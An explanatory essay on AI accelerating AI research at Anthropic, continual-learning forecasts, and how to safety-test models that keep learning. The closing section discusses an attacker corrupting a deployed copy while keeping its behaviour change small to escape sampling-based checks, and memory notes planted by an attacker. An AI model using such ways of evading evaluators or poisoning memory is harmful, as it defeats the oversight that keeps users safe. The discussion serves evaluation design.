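Capability growth would speed up most easily if AI accelerated the research behind the next AI. This is already happening to some extent. METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It concludes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

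METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

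The estimate depends on the choice of data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. A single fall in the delay from six months to one month could produce a rise of 1.4 over one year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that an earlier estimate, before METR included unreleased models, was 1.7. It also says that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make present growth look faster.

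Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

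The staff's own estimates are far higher. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. A standard formula from economics shows how such a large gain for individuals could be compatible with a doubling for the company. If progress depends on labour L and computing C as

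progress = L^β × C^(1−β)

and computing keeps to its old path, a 12-fold rise in labour doubles progress when β is about 0.28. Labour would then have to double again to raise the pace by another 21%.

All this happened without strong continual learning. METR heard that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and does not yet do the research alone. A model that learned the company's codebase and remembered why earlier experiments had failed might be a much better assistant. If this one-time gain doubled the staff's productivity again, the formula would put the rate of progress one fifth higher for as long as the gain lasted.

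The gain could also feed on itself. Let x be the number of index points gained from today, and suppose each point speeds up research by a fraction k:

dx/dt = 15(1 + kx)

With k = 0, an early gain of 6.25 points stays at 6.25 points. If k is 0.02, it grows to 15.4 points after three years, because slightly better models make research slightly faster throughout. But k must also account for research getting harder as people use up the easier ideas. If that effect outweighs the speedup and k is −0.02, the gain shrinks to 2.5 points.

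METR's central figures imply that AI sped up research by about 72% while the index rose 28 or 29 points, which corresponds very roughly to a k of 0.025. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 gives values of k from about 0.005 to 0.035. These figures leave out much of the effect of harder research, and one year at one company is very little to extrapolate from. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and it isn't confident in the result.

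In autumn 2026, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Zvi quotes a new statement in the filing that the company "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold. The filing also warns that Anthropic has not always noticed such accelerations immediately and might not notice future ones in time.

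Companies list every serious risk in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the sentence alone doesn't establish how close Anthropic is. By Zvi's reading, the original filing also presented AI that improves AI as central to Anthropic's business plan, which gives the company a reason to sound optimistic about it. METR's view carries more weight here. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

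### How the forecasts have done

According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. No public product had done this by early December, so the prediction looks wrong for products people can use, though "satisfying" is open to interpretation and a company could have better methods that it hasn't announced.

In August 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". He gave no date or test, so nothing that happened in 2026 could have proved him wrong. Andrej Karpathy's estimate that the field was "three or four or five" big papers away has the same weakness.

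Patel expected a partial version of continual learning in 2026, and expected its developer to call it that. Meta came close on 12 October with Muse Wonder. Griffin (2026), in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*, reports that the model can carry information across "days, weeks, months". Meta calls this active memory, and Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* describes the model as bringing back relevant details from earlier conversations. Such recall is useful, but it doesn't imply that the model becomes more skilled. Cursor's updates are closer to what Patel meant because they change the weights, but Cursor calls them real-time reinforcement learning, so Patel was right about the substance but not yet about the name.

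Cursor already updates one product more often than the *AI 2027* scenario, which has monthly and then weekly updates. Anthropic finished training runs for three unreleased models in July, in August to September and in September to October. That is close to monthly, but these were new models, not updates to one that customers were using. The scenario's more fundamental method isn't due until next year.

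Forecasts of the general pace, by contrast, have been too low. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Zvi thinks progress is now several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He quotes Todd, who had been cautious in the spring, as saying that if the trend in Anthropic's automation data continued, Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027. That trend is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

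Some people were too optimistic in thinking continual learning was nearly solved, and others underestimated how much AI research would speed up without it. These errors are weak evidence about what would happen if a good method arrived now. Little of Patel's five-to-ten-year period has passed.

### Testing a model that changes

If a model keeps learning after release, safety tests run beforehand cover only its starting point. According to Transformer, Yejin Choi warned at Davos that such tests "may not be valid anymore" once models continue to learn.

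The simplest response is to repeat the tests after every update, but good tests take a long time. METR's work at Anthropic took 11 weeks. A developer that updated its model every five hours, as Cursor can, would produce about 370 versions in that time. It could run a short automatic test on each version and a longer one every few weeks, and go back to an earlier version if the longer test found a problem. Users would still have worked with the faulty versions in the meantime. Anthropic has agreed to let evaluators work inside the company, and evaluators in that position could at least start testing a version before anyone used it.

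Separate copies make this harder. If 10,000 customers each have a version that has learned from their own work, a test of one says little about the others. Suppose one copy in a thousand has picked up a dangerous habit. The chance that a random sample of n copies includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is under 10% for 100 copies. A tester would need about 3,000 copies for a 95% chance. It would be cheaper to look first at the copies whose behaviour has changed most, but an attacker who wanted to corrupt a copy would try to keep that change small.

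Testers can also measure how quickly a model learns before it is deployed. They could give it several weeks' worth of practice and feedback on a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks, and test it at intervals. A model that improves from 5% to 60% poses a much greater risk than one that improves from 5% to 8%, but a single test before release would give both the same score. In EdgeBench, roughly the first half of a run was enough to predict average scores for the rest, so short trials may help predict the results of longer ones. But those scores were averaged over many tasks, and a forecast for one dangerous skill over six months would be much less certain.

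Some of this applies to models whose weights never change. A tester who examines a product like Muse Wonder on its first day finds an empty memory, but a customer may use it with a year of saved notes, some of them wrong and some perhaps planted by an attacker. The tester has to fill the memory first to find out how the product behaves with such notes.
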